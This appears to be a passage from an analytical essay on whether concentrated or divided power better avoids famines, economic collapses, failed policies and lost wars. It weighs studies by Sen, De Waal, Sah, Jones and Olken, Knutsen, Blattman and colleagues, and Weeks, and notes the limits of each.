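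A later analysis of 102 low-income and emerging countries, from 1972 to 2006, also linked democracy to fewer famine deaths. It used mostly the same disaster database and overlapping years, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. Among both autocracies and democracies, it found fewer deaths where governments were effective and less corrupt, though this result rests on fewer than 500 observations. Another researcher, using a different measure of famine, found no systematic correlation between democracy and whether famines occur. These findings are compatible if democracy does more to limit deaths than to prevent famines from starting.

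In a simpler comparison, De Waal plotted famines against a freedom of expression score from 0 to 1. Among the countries he examined most closely, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988. When he added the rest of the foundation's cases, very few famines had occurred in countries that scored above their regional average. Almost all of these were in collapsed or incapable states, or among targeted minorities, as in northern Uganda and the Tigray region of Ethiopia. The remaining case was Madagascar, where a long drought was the only cause and far fewer people died.

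De Waal concludes that most famines, especially big ones, "strike in the dark." The pattern is notable, but he did not adjust for wealth or war, and war can bring both censorship and hunger. He also looked for explanations of the exceptions after seeing which countries they were. Allowing enough excuses, such as weak states, targeted minorities and small death tolls, would make it hard for any famine to count against the theory.

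### Democracies that had famines

The Indian state of Bihar, with about 50 million people, suffered a severe drought in 1966–67. Sen counts it as a famine that India prevented. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that it was a famine by Sen's own criteria, which are a sudden collapse in food consumption and a widening gap between social groups. One survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Another found that in the worst areas farmers ate 1,840 calories a day and laborers only 1,210.

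The number of deaths is uncertain. Official registrations show 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, which would mean roughly 50,000 and 175,000 deaths. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna consider these records too poor to establish or rule out substantial famine mortality. They put more trust in the figures for infant deaths, which rose most in the districts with the worst drought.

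Politics slowed the response in Bihar. The central government at first refused to help because it thought the state government incompetent, although the same party ran both. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. It lost, and its successor made the declaration in April 1967. Voters removed the government, as Sen's theory predicts, but the approaching election had given that government a reason to deny the problem. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it had asked for, most of it from the United States. According to Plümper and Neumayer, it is hard to know whether India would have prevented a much larger disaster on its own.

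A drought in the western state of Maharashtra in 1972–73 may also have caused some famine deaths, though Sen cites India's response to it as a success. De Waal suggests that India was then moving toward the Emergency, when the government suspended civil liberties. But the Emergency began only in 1975, so it cannot explain much about what happened two years earlier.

Sudan is the most serious exception. It had competitive elections and a free press from 1986 to 1989, yet around 250,000 people died in the south in 1988. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in the national assembly and the press mostly ignored them. The government was also fighting rebels there. Plümper and Neumayer argue that in such a war a government has little to gain by feeding people on the other side, and that its own supporters may even approve if it doesn't. One can reply that a country at war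 with part of its population is not a functioning democracy, but this defends the strong version only by limiting it to countries where the likely victims already have political influence.

The famines in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 were smaller, and their causes seem to have been different. Malawi's government had almost no freedom to set economic policy and may have been unable to respond. Niger's government denied that there was a famine, and the victims had little political influence. More reporting might have helped in Niger, but a poor state can lack the means to correct a problem even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

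### Ukraine, Ireland and Bengal

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 is hard to regard as an error that the government would have undone once it knew. About seven million people died, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine, where death rates were four to six times those in Russia. Some historians regard the famine as a deliberate attack on Ukrainians. Others blame bad weather and harsh policies that applied to every grain-growing region, and no one has found a written order from Stalin to starve Ukraine.

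Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, tested these explanations with new data on Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Because the Soviet government had manipulated its harvest figures, they reconstructed production from once-secret procurement records and from weather and geography. They found that Ukraine grew enough grain in 1932 to feed itself. Provinces that grew less grain per person did not have higher death rates, which is hard to explain if the weather caused the famine. Death rates were higher where more of the population was ethnically Ukrainian, even among provinces that had grown the same amount.

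The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians, which accounts for about half of the difference in deaths. The pattern held in Russia and Belarus too, so a mistaken estimate of Ukraine's harvest cannot explain it. The procurement targets planners published in 1928 already showed the same bias. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics.

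Nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, so these rates had to be inferred from the mix of people in each place. The 92 percent measures unequal treatment, not how many deaths Stalin intended. Still, news of starvation had reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, and the government did not lower procurement. Hungry peasants ate their seed grain, which made the next harvest smaller. More accurate reporting would have done little for people whose hunger the government already knew about. In the Great Leap famine, by contrast, many of the victims were the leaders' own supporters.

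Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943 had rulers who answered mostly to voters in Britain. Sen excludes both famines as cases of "alien rule." This is reasonable for Bengal, but Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801 and elected members of Parliament, although few Irish people could vote. The exclusion leaves Sen's claim intact, but it also implies that a parliament and a press elsewhere are not enough to protect people with little say in who governs them.

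In Bengal, news eventually made a difference. According to the Daily Maverick, the British controlled the press so tightly that even Parliament did not know what was happening, and Bengal went on exporting rice. Then Ian Stephens, who edited *The Statesman* in Calcutta, published graphic reports anyway, and the government eventually stopped the exports and provided free meals. Local officials must already have known about the famine, since starving villagers were dying in front of Calcutta's restaurants. Publication probably mattered because it informed people in London who could overrule those officials and would be embarrassed by the deaths, although the victims had no vote there. But this is a journalist's brief summary, and 2 to 3 million people died before or despite the response.

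### Famines since 2024

UN agencies and aid organizations use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to judge whether hunger amounts to famine. The IPC's *Sudan* (2025) reported famine in El Fasher and in the besieged town of Kadugli. It was the second time in less than a year that the IPC's review committee had confirmed famine in the country. WFP USA's *Famine Conditions Confirmed in Sudan's El Fasher and Kadugli* reported that fighting had largely cut both towns off from trade and aid, while hunger eased where the conflict subsided. Action Against Hunger reported that the IPC's 2026 data showed two more areas of North Darfur, Um Baru and Kernoi, above famine thresholds.

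The committee also confirmed famine in part of the Gaza Strip in 2025, a finding Israel disputed. Aaj TV's *Famine hits Gaza and Sudan as global hunger crisis deepens* describes this as the first time since global tracking began that two regions had reached the highest level at once. De Waal lists Gaza among the famines that affected a targeted minority. Israel has elections and opposition parties, but Gaza's residents cannot vote in them, which puts them in much the same position as the people of Bengal in 1943.

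Ignorance was not the main cause of these famines, since monitors had been publishing warnings and the fighting forces could see the sieges they were conducting. In allAfrica's *'Famine Is Never Inevitable'* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres discussed the danger of famine in Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan and said that the world knows the signs and the remedies: "What is missing is the political will to act in time." He was appealing for help and had reason to stress will over capacity, but the reports from Sudan support his claim.

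But war also makes hunger harder to measure. Conditions in Dilling, another besieged Sudanese town, seemed similar to those in Kadugli, but the IPC could not classify them for lack of data. In February the IPC (2026) warned that many inaccessible areas might be just as badly off. De Waal observes that almost everywhere famine monitors work, the authorities try to stop them or manipulate their findings. Someone starving people on purpose has as much reason to suppress the figures as an official covering up a mistake.

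### Detecting errors and caring about the victims

Information prevents a famine only when it reaches someone willing and able to stop it. Such people existed in London in 1943 and probably in Beijing in 1959, although Mao had also rejected warnings. Ukrainians in 1932 had nobody like that in Moscow, and neither the government nor most voters in Sudan seem to have cared enough about southerners in 1988. Elections can give a government a reason to act, but only if the victims' votes count or other voters take their side. The book that contains *Democracies and Famines* (2016) covers four cases of state-made hunger, and in all four the government had denied its victims the vote and a free press. Because the book is about state crimes, its cases cannot show how often people with full rights starve.

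Plümper and Neumayer cite an estimate that between 70 and 80 million people may have died in famines in the twentieth century. Sen's figure of nearly 30 million for the Great Leap famine would be about two fifths of that total. Our estimate of how many of the century's famine deaths resulted from error therefore depends heavily on how much of that famine we attribute to Mao's ignorance rather than his indifference.

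Famine is therefore better evidence against unaccountable power than against a single point of failure. A well-meaning ruler with accurate statistics might have avoided much of the Great Leap famine without holding an election, but accurate statistics would not have saved people whom the ruler regarded as enemies.

Indifference to hunger can also reduce what people know about it. Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, reports that aid to the five countries in the greatest danger fell by two thirds between 2022 and 2025. An official at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told her the cuts were also making it harder to collect data on how bad the hunger was.

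## How concentrated power affects the spread of economic results

Famines are rare, so a single one can dominate a comparison of regimes, as Bangladesh's 1974 famine did. Growth figures exist for nearly every country and year, and they also let researchers ask whether concentrated power makes results worse on average or only more variable.

### Authority divided like an investment

Sah likens the people who govern a society to investment managers. Suppose an investor picks managers at random from the same pool and gives each an equal share of the money. Hiring ten managers instead of one makes the total return less variable, because one bad manager can lose only a tenth of the money. The expected return stays the same, because each manager is equally likely to be good. Sah argues that spreading authority among many people makes a society's results less variable in the same way, and that the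 effect is largest when people differ greatly in ability.

Suppose that under one decider an economy grows by 2 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that any year below −4 percent does lasting damage. That threshold is two standard deviations below the average, so if growth follows a normal distribution, the risk is about 2.3 percent a year. If ten deciders each run a tenth of the economy and their results are independent, the standard deviation of the total falls to 3/√10, or about 0.95 points. The threshold is then more than six standard deviations below the average, and a year that bad will practically never happen.

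Ten deciders in the same country would face the same world economy and read the same forecasts, so their results would probably be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula for correlated errors gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and a chance of about 0.35 percent that any given year is ruinous. Assuming that each year is independent, the chance of at least one ruinous year in thirty is about 50 percent with one decider and 10 percent with ten correlated ones.

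A single decider could offset this disadvantage by producing faster growth. In the example, average growth would have to be about 4.1 percent instead of 2 percent to bring the yearly risk down to 0.35 percent. Advocates of central control have often promised such gains from better coordination. Soviet planners, for instance, expected one authority to run agriculture more efficiently than many separate farms could. Sah replies that coordination depends on error-prone communication and causes delays because many decisions have to wait for others. He does not claim that centralized and decentralized societies do equally well on average in practice.

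Sah's real-world example of a threshold is a country that loses its credit rating. Borrowing becomes very expensive, projects stop, and industry and banks suffer for years. One bad dictator can push a society below such a threshold within a few years, and a better successor then starts from a much worse position. The argument is plausible, but Sah gives no data on how common such thresholds are.

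A threshold can also favor concentrated power when a country is already heading for disaster, because the country then has less to lose from a gamble. If growth in the example averaged −5 percent, one decider would avoid ruin 37 percent of the time, while ten independent deciders would avoid it only 15 percent of the time.

The analogy also holds only if people can divide authority as they divide money. Different managers can run different farms and companies, but a country either goes to war or it doesn't. For a decision like that, having more decision-makers helps only if they judge better together or can veto one another's mistakes.

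### Choosing the ruler carefully

Sah takes seriously the argument that a society might take more care in choosing a person on whom so much depends. For about two thousand years, imperial China used elaborate methods to select a small group of powerful officials, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations themselves. Britain also selected its colonial administrators rigorously.

Sah doubts that selection can solve the problem. Once candidates understand an examination, passing it depends more on coaching and less on ability. The qualities a society needs also change faster than its selection methods, and nobody can fully predict them. A large group of decision-makers is more likely to include some people with the qualities that turn out to matter.

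Selection mistakes can also persist, because bad managers tend to choose bad successors. Suppose an organization has ten managers, and that good managers choose a good successor 80 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of the managers will be good on average, whether each chooses one successor or a single manager chooses all ten. But the chance that at least seven of the ten are bad at any given time is about 2 percent if each manager chooses one successor, and about 13 percent if one manager chooses them all.

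### When a leader dies in office

If Sah is right, growth should depend more on who the leader is where the leader has more power. This is hard to test because the economy also affects who leads, as when a recession brings down a leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

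Growth changed more than usual after a leader's death, but the rises and falls cancelled out on average. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Among autocrats the figure is 2.1 points, enough to make a country 23 percent richer after ten years than it would be under an average autocrat. They detected no effect in democracies. The effects were strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature.

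Growth changed sharply after some leaders died. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in 1986. Jones and Olken chose these cases as illustrations, and growth does not appear to have changed in many of the others.

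Their test would also miss leaders' effects in democracies if each leader resembled the last, as might happen when the same party picks both. Even then, growth would depend less on one person's abilities, as Sah's argument predicts.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a different test to separate leaders' effects from chance. They also found significant effects, particularly outside democracies. According to UChicago News' *Politicians take credit for economic growth or reduced crime*, they estimated that replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better adds about 1.5 points of growth, the same as Jones and Olken's estimate for all leaders.

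### Two centuries of growth

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) compares growth in democracies and autocracies using data that cover 184 countries and go back to 1789. The table shows average yearly growth in income per person over whole decades.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
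| The worst tenth of decades fell below | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| The worst twentieth fell below | −0.5% | −2.7% |

An economy that shrinks by 2.7 percent a year loses about a quarter of its size in a decade. The gap also appears over longer periods. Between 1950 and 2000, average growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2 percent a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to almost 6 percent in Taiwan. None of the more democratic countries averaged negative growth over that period.

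Some of this difference probably reflects the countries themselves rather than how they are governed. A country that depends on oil, for example, would have volatile growth under any regime. When Knutsen adjusted for lasting differences between countries, the link between autocracy and volatile growth weakened. It was no longer statistically significant when he classed regimes as either democracies or autocracies, though it remained significant when he used a finer scale of democracy. He also found that moving from democracy to autocracy raised the chance of a shrinking economy five years later by about 5 percentage points, compared with an overall chance of 34 percent.

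These results support Sah's argument about variation. But the autocracies also grew more slowly on average, which his analogy does not explain.

### The personalist penalty

Part of the explanation may be that "autocracy" covers different kinds of regime. In a personalist autocracy, such as Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko or Iraq under Saddam Hussein, one ruler or a tiny circle holds power unrestrained by any party, army or legislature. In an institutionalized autocracy, such as Mexico during its long one-party rule, at least one of those bodies restrains the leader.

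In *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised 2026), Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu compared economic growth in democracies and the two kinds of autocracy, using data from 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

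Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Institutionalized autocracies fit Sah's analogy well because they had this wider spread but almost the same average growth as democracies. Personalist autocracies had lower average growth.

These averages could reflect differences between countries, or the tendency of regimes to change during recessions. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated how income per person changed when a country's regime changed, adjusting for each country's lasting characteristics, events that affected all countries in a given year, and income in the previous four years.

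They first compared democracies with all autocracies, using eight common ways of classifying regimes. In five of the eight, a change to autocracy lowered income by between 0.5 and 0.8 percent in the first year, and the other three showed no significant difference. They then separated personalist from institutionalized autocracies, pairing six measures of personalism with measures of autocracy in seven combinations. In three of the seven, personalist autocracies did significantly worse than institutionalized ones, by 0.9 to 1.1 percent of income in the first year. Institutionalized autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven.

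Blattman and colleagues conclude that if autocracy slows growth, the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes. The pattern did not depend on any one country, on extreme episodes of growth or on planned economies. It also did not simply reflect how autocratic a regime was. The Soviet Union after Stalin was very autocratic but fairly institutionalized, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez held elections but had highly concentrated power.

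Three of the seven results show a significant penalty, but two of those use the same measure of personalism, so they are weaker evidence than results from three different measures would be. The shared measure takes account of how many offices the ruler holds and how free the ruler is from the party and the army. The third result uses a count of the branches of government that can veto a change in policy. With the other four measures, the difference was not significant, and in three it slightly favored personalist rule. The six measures also correlate weakly, mostly at around 0.2. They broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but they disagree about China under Mao.

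The finding that institutionalized autocracies match democracies is also imprecise. In the first of the seven combinations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.65 percent of income below democracies to 0.7 percent above them. That range includes the 0.6 percent penalty estimated for all autocracies under the same classification, so institutionalized autocracies could have a penalty of that size.

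### Mistakes or theft

Slow growth under personalist rulers does not show that they made more mistakes. Blattman and colleagues suggest that such rulers may be badly informed or may surround themselves with loyal but incompetent people, but they did not test either explanation. They tested several others, and the results depended on how they measured personalism. When they measured it by the ruler's offices and freedom from restraint, personalist regimes had less private investment, lower productivity and more riots than institutionalized ones. When they measured it by counting vetoes, personalist regimes had lower productivity, fewer children in school, higher child mortality and more civil war. They found no consistent difference in inflation, trade or market reforms with either measure.

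Investors may stay away because a ruler could seize their property, and schools may suffer because the ruler spends the money on a few supporters. Neither counts as an error if an error is a result the ruler would want to undo on learning the truth. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) reports that Mobutu amassed about $5 billion while average income in Zaire fell by more than half. He probably knew what he was doing. Worse economic results under such rulers are therefore evidence against unchecked power, but only indirect evidence that a well-meaning ruler would do badly alone.

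### How hard it is to recognize a good ruler

Admirers of strong government cite successes such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, but Sah gave no count of how common such successes are. Rizio and Skali tested whether autocrats with unusually fast growth are more common than chance would predict. They studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and looked for autocrats under whom growth was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5 percent of autocrats would fall into each group by chance. Growth was significantly above the average under 3.3 percent of autocrats, which is not significantly more than chance would produce, and significantly below it under 6.8 percent, which is significantly more.

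Even the successful autocrats may not deserve much credit for growth. Growth in the five or ten years after they took power was not significantly different from growth beforehand, so most of them seem to have inherited an economy that was already doing well. Growth did fall under the unsuccessful autocrats. This asymmetry conflicts with a simple version of Sah's analogy, in which concentrated power should produce unusually good results as often as unusually bad ones.

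Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, doubt that growth figures can identify good and bad leaders. They adapted a method that education researchers use to estimate how much a teacher improves students' test scores. Their version separates a leader's effect from the country's usual growth, events that affected the whole region, and random variation. For 602 of the 646 leaders who held office for at least three years, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

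Deng Xiaoping, who is famous for China's economic boom, was not one of the 44 leaders whose effect stood out, partly because China also grew quickly under other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower was among the significantly bad ones, partly because growth in Europe was so high at the time. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth while they were in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that every leader was equally good.

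These results don't contradict Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter in general. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.33 points, close to Jones and Olken's 1.5. Researchers can establish statistically that some leaders are much better than others without being able to identify which ones. This fits Estlund's objection to rule by a capable few.

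Easterly and Pennings find less support for the idea that leaders matter more in autocracies. They estimate that the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth is 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, but the difference is not statistically significant. Random year-to-year variation was much larger in autocracies, at 5.0 points compared with 2.6. By these figures, leaders account for only about a quarter of the extra variation in autocracies' average growth over ten-year periods of rule, and random variation accounts for most of the rest.

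But this method may understate autocrats' influence, because it assumes that a leader's effect is the same every year. If a ruler causes a boom one year and a slump the next, the method treats both as random. The comparison is also less clear because the "autocracies" include countries that moved in and out of democracy.

### Parties and legislatures

Knutsen also compared autocracies with one another. Single-party regimes grew about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, which agrees with Blattman and colleagues. Growth was also faster where political parties were better organized, with a difference of 1.8 percentage points between the bottom and the top of the scale.

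Knutsen did not find that stronger legislative constraints on an autocrat improved growth. Autocracies with a legislature grew slightly faster than those without one, but those whose legislatures could investigate and restrain the ruler more effectively grew slightly more slowly. The second result became stronger when he also accounted for parties and other institutions. Blattman and colleagues likewise found no growth penalty for personalist rule when they used a measure of formal constraints on the chief executive. Earlier research had found that legislatures with real power helped growth, but it covered a much shorter period. Knutsen warns that measurement errors or reverse causation could explain some of his results and treats none of them as conclusive.

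If legislative constraints don't raise growth, that weakens the claim that any check on a ruler makes a country richer, but it does less to weaken the claim that checks prevent extreme results. A legislature that can block bad projects will also block some good ones, so average growth may stay the same while both disasters and booms become rarer. This explanation fits Jones and Olken's finding that autocrats affect growth less where there is a legislature, but Knutsen did not test whether legislative constraints make growth vary less.

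### Falsified growth figures

All of these studies depend on economic statistics that autocrats may have falsified. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked official figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which increases with economic activity and is hard to fake. He used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. The same increase in light corresponded to higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

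Governments overstate their economic figures more when they have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez says that governments mostly inflate the figures for public investment and their own consumption, which outsiders cannot easily check. They tend not to inflate trade figures, because their trading partners keep records too.

Falsified figures could be hiding slower growth in institutionalized autocracies than in democracies. If we apply Martinez's correction to Blattman and colleagues' averages, growth falls from 2.31 to about 1.7 percent in institutionalized autocracies and from 1.37 to about 1 percent in personalist ones, so institutionalized autocracies no longer match democracies. This calculation is rough because most of the growth figures are from before 1992. Blattman and colleagues checked whether personalist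 regimes understate their income, which could make their growth look slower than it is. They found no consistent evidence of this, but both kinds of autocracy could still be overstating their income.

The effect on the spread depends on which years governments falsify. If they exaggerated booms and slumps alike by 35 percent, correcting the figures would reduce Knutsen's standard deviation for autocracies from 3.2 to about 2.4 points, not much more than the 2.1 points for democracies. But a government has a strong reason to hide a slump and little reason to exaggerate one. If autocrats mostly hide slumps, their worst years were even worse than reported.

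### When there is only one draw

A wide spread of economic results matters less when there are many countries and the damage is temporary, because the countries that did well can help the others recover. If one ruler governs everyone, there is no other country to help.

Suppose the world has ten equal regions, and any ruler has a 5 percent chance in each generation of ruining whatever they govern. The expected loss in the first generation is 5 percent of the world, whether there is one ruler or ten independent ones. But if the surviving regions can rebuild a ruined one before the next generation, a world with ten rulers is lost only when all ten fail in the same generation, which has a chance of about one in ten trillion. With one ruler, the chance of losing the whole world is 5 percent in the first generation and 64 percent over twenty generations.

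The advantage of having ten rulers instead of one depends on the surviving regions' ability to rebuild the ruined ones. If ruin is permanent for each region, the expected loss after twenty generations is 64 percent of the world with either one ruler or ten. The surviving regions must also be safe from other rulers' mistakes. If any one of the ten rulers could ruin the whole world, the unilateralist's curse would apply, and a single ruler would be safer.

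The growth record provides little evidence about permanent ruin, because even very badly governed economies could recover, as China's and Mozambique's did. They could recover partly because rulers die. Each death that Jones and Olken studied gave a country a new leader, who might govern better or worse. A country would not get that chance under a ruler or institution that nobody could replace.

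## How mistaken policies and wars are stopped, or not

A bad policy can end when the ruler dies, but that is slow. A government can also correct a mistake while the person who made it is still in charge. For that to happen, someone must measure the harm, the report must reach people with the power to act, and they must admit that the policy is failing and reverse it.

A failure at any of the four steps that follow the harm leaves the policy in place. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the policy ends only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Perfect measurement alone would raise that to 51 percent. A second, independent route through all four steps, such as an opposition party with its own sources and a real chance of taking office, would raise it to 65 percent. In the Great Leap famine, correction stalled first when provincial officials withheld the true harvest figures, and again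 at Lushan, when Mao refused to admit what Peng Dehuai had told him.

### Four policies and how they ended

The table compares two policies of Communist dictatorships with two of elected governments. The dates of the first warnings involve some judgment, since all four policies had critics from early on.

| Policy | Start | First credible warning | Reversal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenko's biology, Soviet Union | 1935, with Stalin's public support | 1936, from field trials | 1965 | Some 3,000 biologists dismissed or jailed; genetics crippled for a generation |
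| Abortion ban, Romania | October 1966 | Late 1960s, from death registrations | December 1989 | About 10,000 women dead from unsafe abortions |
| Prohibition, United States | January 1920 | 1926, at Senate hearings | December 1933 | Thousands of deaths from toxic liquor; roughly $11 billion in lost federal taxes |
| Poll tax, Britain | April 1989 in Scotland, 1990 in England and Wales | May 1985, from the finance minister | Announced March 1991, complete in 1993 | At least £1.5 billion |

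Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised Soviet leaders quick gains in yield from soaking and chilling seed before sowing, and he rejected genetics. In 1936 the plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues published field trials that showed almost no gain. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Stalin approved a speech in which Lysenko made his own views official doctrine. About 300 scientists signed a letter of protest to the party leadership in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev kept protecting him. Lysenko lost his institute in 1965, a few months after Khrushchev lost power. Correction stalled because the leaders would not admit the mistake, even though they had evidence against Lysenko for almost thirty years.

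Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions in Romania to raise the birth rate. Births almost doubled in a year, from about 274,000 to 528,000, then fell back as women turned to illegal abortions. Health officials recorded women's deaths from these abortions, but the regime hid the figures from the public, and in the 1980s Ceaușescu enforced the ban more harshly. A new government lifted the ban the day after his execution, and maternal mortality roughly halved within a year. Ceaușescu may not have cared how many women died, in which case the deaths came from indifference rather than error.

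Newspapers reported the failures of Prohibition widely, but the last step, repeal, was hard because the ban was part of the Constitution. Removing it required the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. These requirements are meant to keep bad amendments out, but they also make a bad amendment hard to remove. States had some freedom in the meantime, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Prohibition as a whole was also less clearly a mistake than its reputation suggests. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent.

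The British poll tax replaced a local property tax with a flat charge on nearly every adult. In 1985 Nigel Lawson, the finance minister, warned the ministers deciding on it that it would be "completely unworkable and politically catastrophic," but they went ahead. Once the bills arrived, millions of people didn't pay, and a demonstration in London turned into a riot. Conservative members of Parliament forced out Margaret Thatcher in November 1990, and her successor announced the end of the tax four months later. The estimate of £1.5 billion comes from a 1994 history of the tax by David Butler, Andrew Adonis and Tony Travers.

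All four reversals followed the defeat or removal of a leader. Herbert Hoover, for example, lost the presidency in 1932 to an opponent who had pledged to repeal Prohibition. Successors can admit a mistake more easily because it was not theirs. In the United States and Britain, replacing the leader took an election or a party vote. In the Soviet Union it took a plot within the leadership, and in Romania it took a revolution in which more than a thousand people died.

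Four notorious cases can't show how quickly each kind of government usually stops its mistakes, and a different selection could have made democracies look slower or dictatorships quicker. Elected governments also err badly and often. In *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013), the political scientists Anthony King and Ivor Crewe examined a dozen British failures under both main parties since about 1980. Besides the poll tax, these failures included the mis-selling of private pensions, a child support agency that failed to collect much of the money owed, and a costly contract to modernize the London Underground. King and Crewe counted a failure as a blunder only if the government missed its aims, or achieved them at a wildly disproportionate cost, because of its own mistakes.

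King and Crewe blamed some of these failures on groupthink and on ministers who knew little about how poorer people lived. They also blamed a system in which ministers changed jobs so often that few were still in place when their projects failed, and in which Parliament rarely altered the government's bills. Voters could not stop such failures, only punish the government afterward. Because the book covers only blunders, it gives no rate either.

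### Personalist rulers and the wars they start

Wars allow a better comparison, because researchers can count all the wars in a period and record who started them and who lost. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that dictators differ greatly in whether anyone around them can punish a foreign policy failure. She sorted dictatorships by whether other members of the regime can remove the leader and whether the people in charge are civilians or soldiers. A civilian leader who answers to other civilians runs a "machine," and a military leader who answers to other officers runs a "junta." Personalist rulers, who answer to nobody, are "bosses" if they are civilians and "strongmen" if they are soldiers.

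*Why Putin is Losing* (Koning 2022) reports Weeks's finding that, between 1921 and 2007, personalist rulers lost between 56 and 73 percent of the wars they started, while democracies and more constrained autocracies lost between 26 and 28 percent. Personalist rulers also started wars more often. In a roundtable on Weeks's book *Dictators at War and Peace*, Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) note that machines, Weeks's term for civilian autocracies in which elites constrain the leader, were no more likely than democracies to start armed disputes and just as likely to win them. Personalist regimes also had slower economic growth than other autocracies.

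Juntas started more disputes than democracies and machines did, but they were not significantly more likely to win or lose their wars. Alexander Downes, a political scientist in the roundtable, thinks that Weeks's categories leave out civilian governments that have to fear their own armies, such as Imperial Japan, Germany under Wilhelm II and Egypt in 1967. Officers in such a country may threaten to remove a leader who resists war, or may start the fighting without clear approval. A second center of power then makes war more likely, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, suggested that Communist ideology might explain some of Weeks's results and pointed out that the Persian Gulf monarchies do not fit her types easily.

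A high rate of defeat does not have to come from bad judgment. Suppose a leader gains *G* from winning a war and loses *L* from losing it. Starting the war pays if the probability of winning, *p*, satisfies *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

An elected leader who would lose three times as much from defeat as he would gain from victory should fight only if his chance of winning is at least 75 percent. A dictator who would lose only half as much from defeat as he would gain from victory should fight whenever his chance is better than one in three. Even if both estimate their chances perfectly, the dictator will lose a larger share of his wars. Weeks found that unconstrained leaders were far more likely than constrained ones to stay in office after a defeat. Her loss rates therefore reflect both mistakes and gambles whose harms fell on other people.

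### Do democracies choose their wars better?

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam report in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative in battle. Reiter adds in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010) that elected leaders are better informed, because the press can criticize their plans and generals who owe their rank to merit can give unwelcome advice without fear of punishment.

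Democracies should do well in every war if they win because they fight better, but best in the wars they start if they win because they choose their wars carefully. An earlier test, *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam, 1998), found that democracies were more likely to win whether or not they had started the war, and that their advantage was larger when they had.

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, recounted the wars and got similar totals, but doubted that democracy explained them. Of 31 wars involving democracies, three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent. In 51 wars between sides that differed in how democratic they were, the more democratic side won 36, or 71 percent. Desch points out that several of these victories are weak evidence about the effect of democracy, because some were against much weaker opponents and in others a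 dictatorship supplied most of the winning alliance's strength, as he argues the Soviet Union did against Germany. Counting the Second World War as a single democratic victory also leaves out the Battle of France in 1940, when Germany quickly defeated four democracies with about the same combined strength as its own.

*The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies win because they fight alongside larger and more powerful coalitions. This would still be an advantage of democracy, but one unrelated to catching errors.

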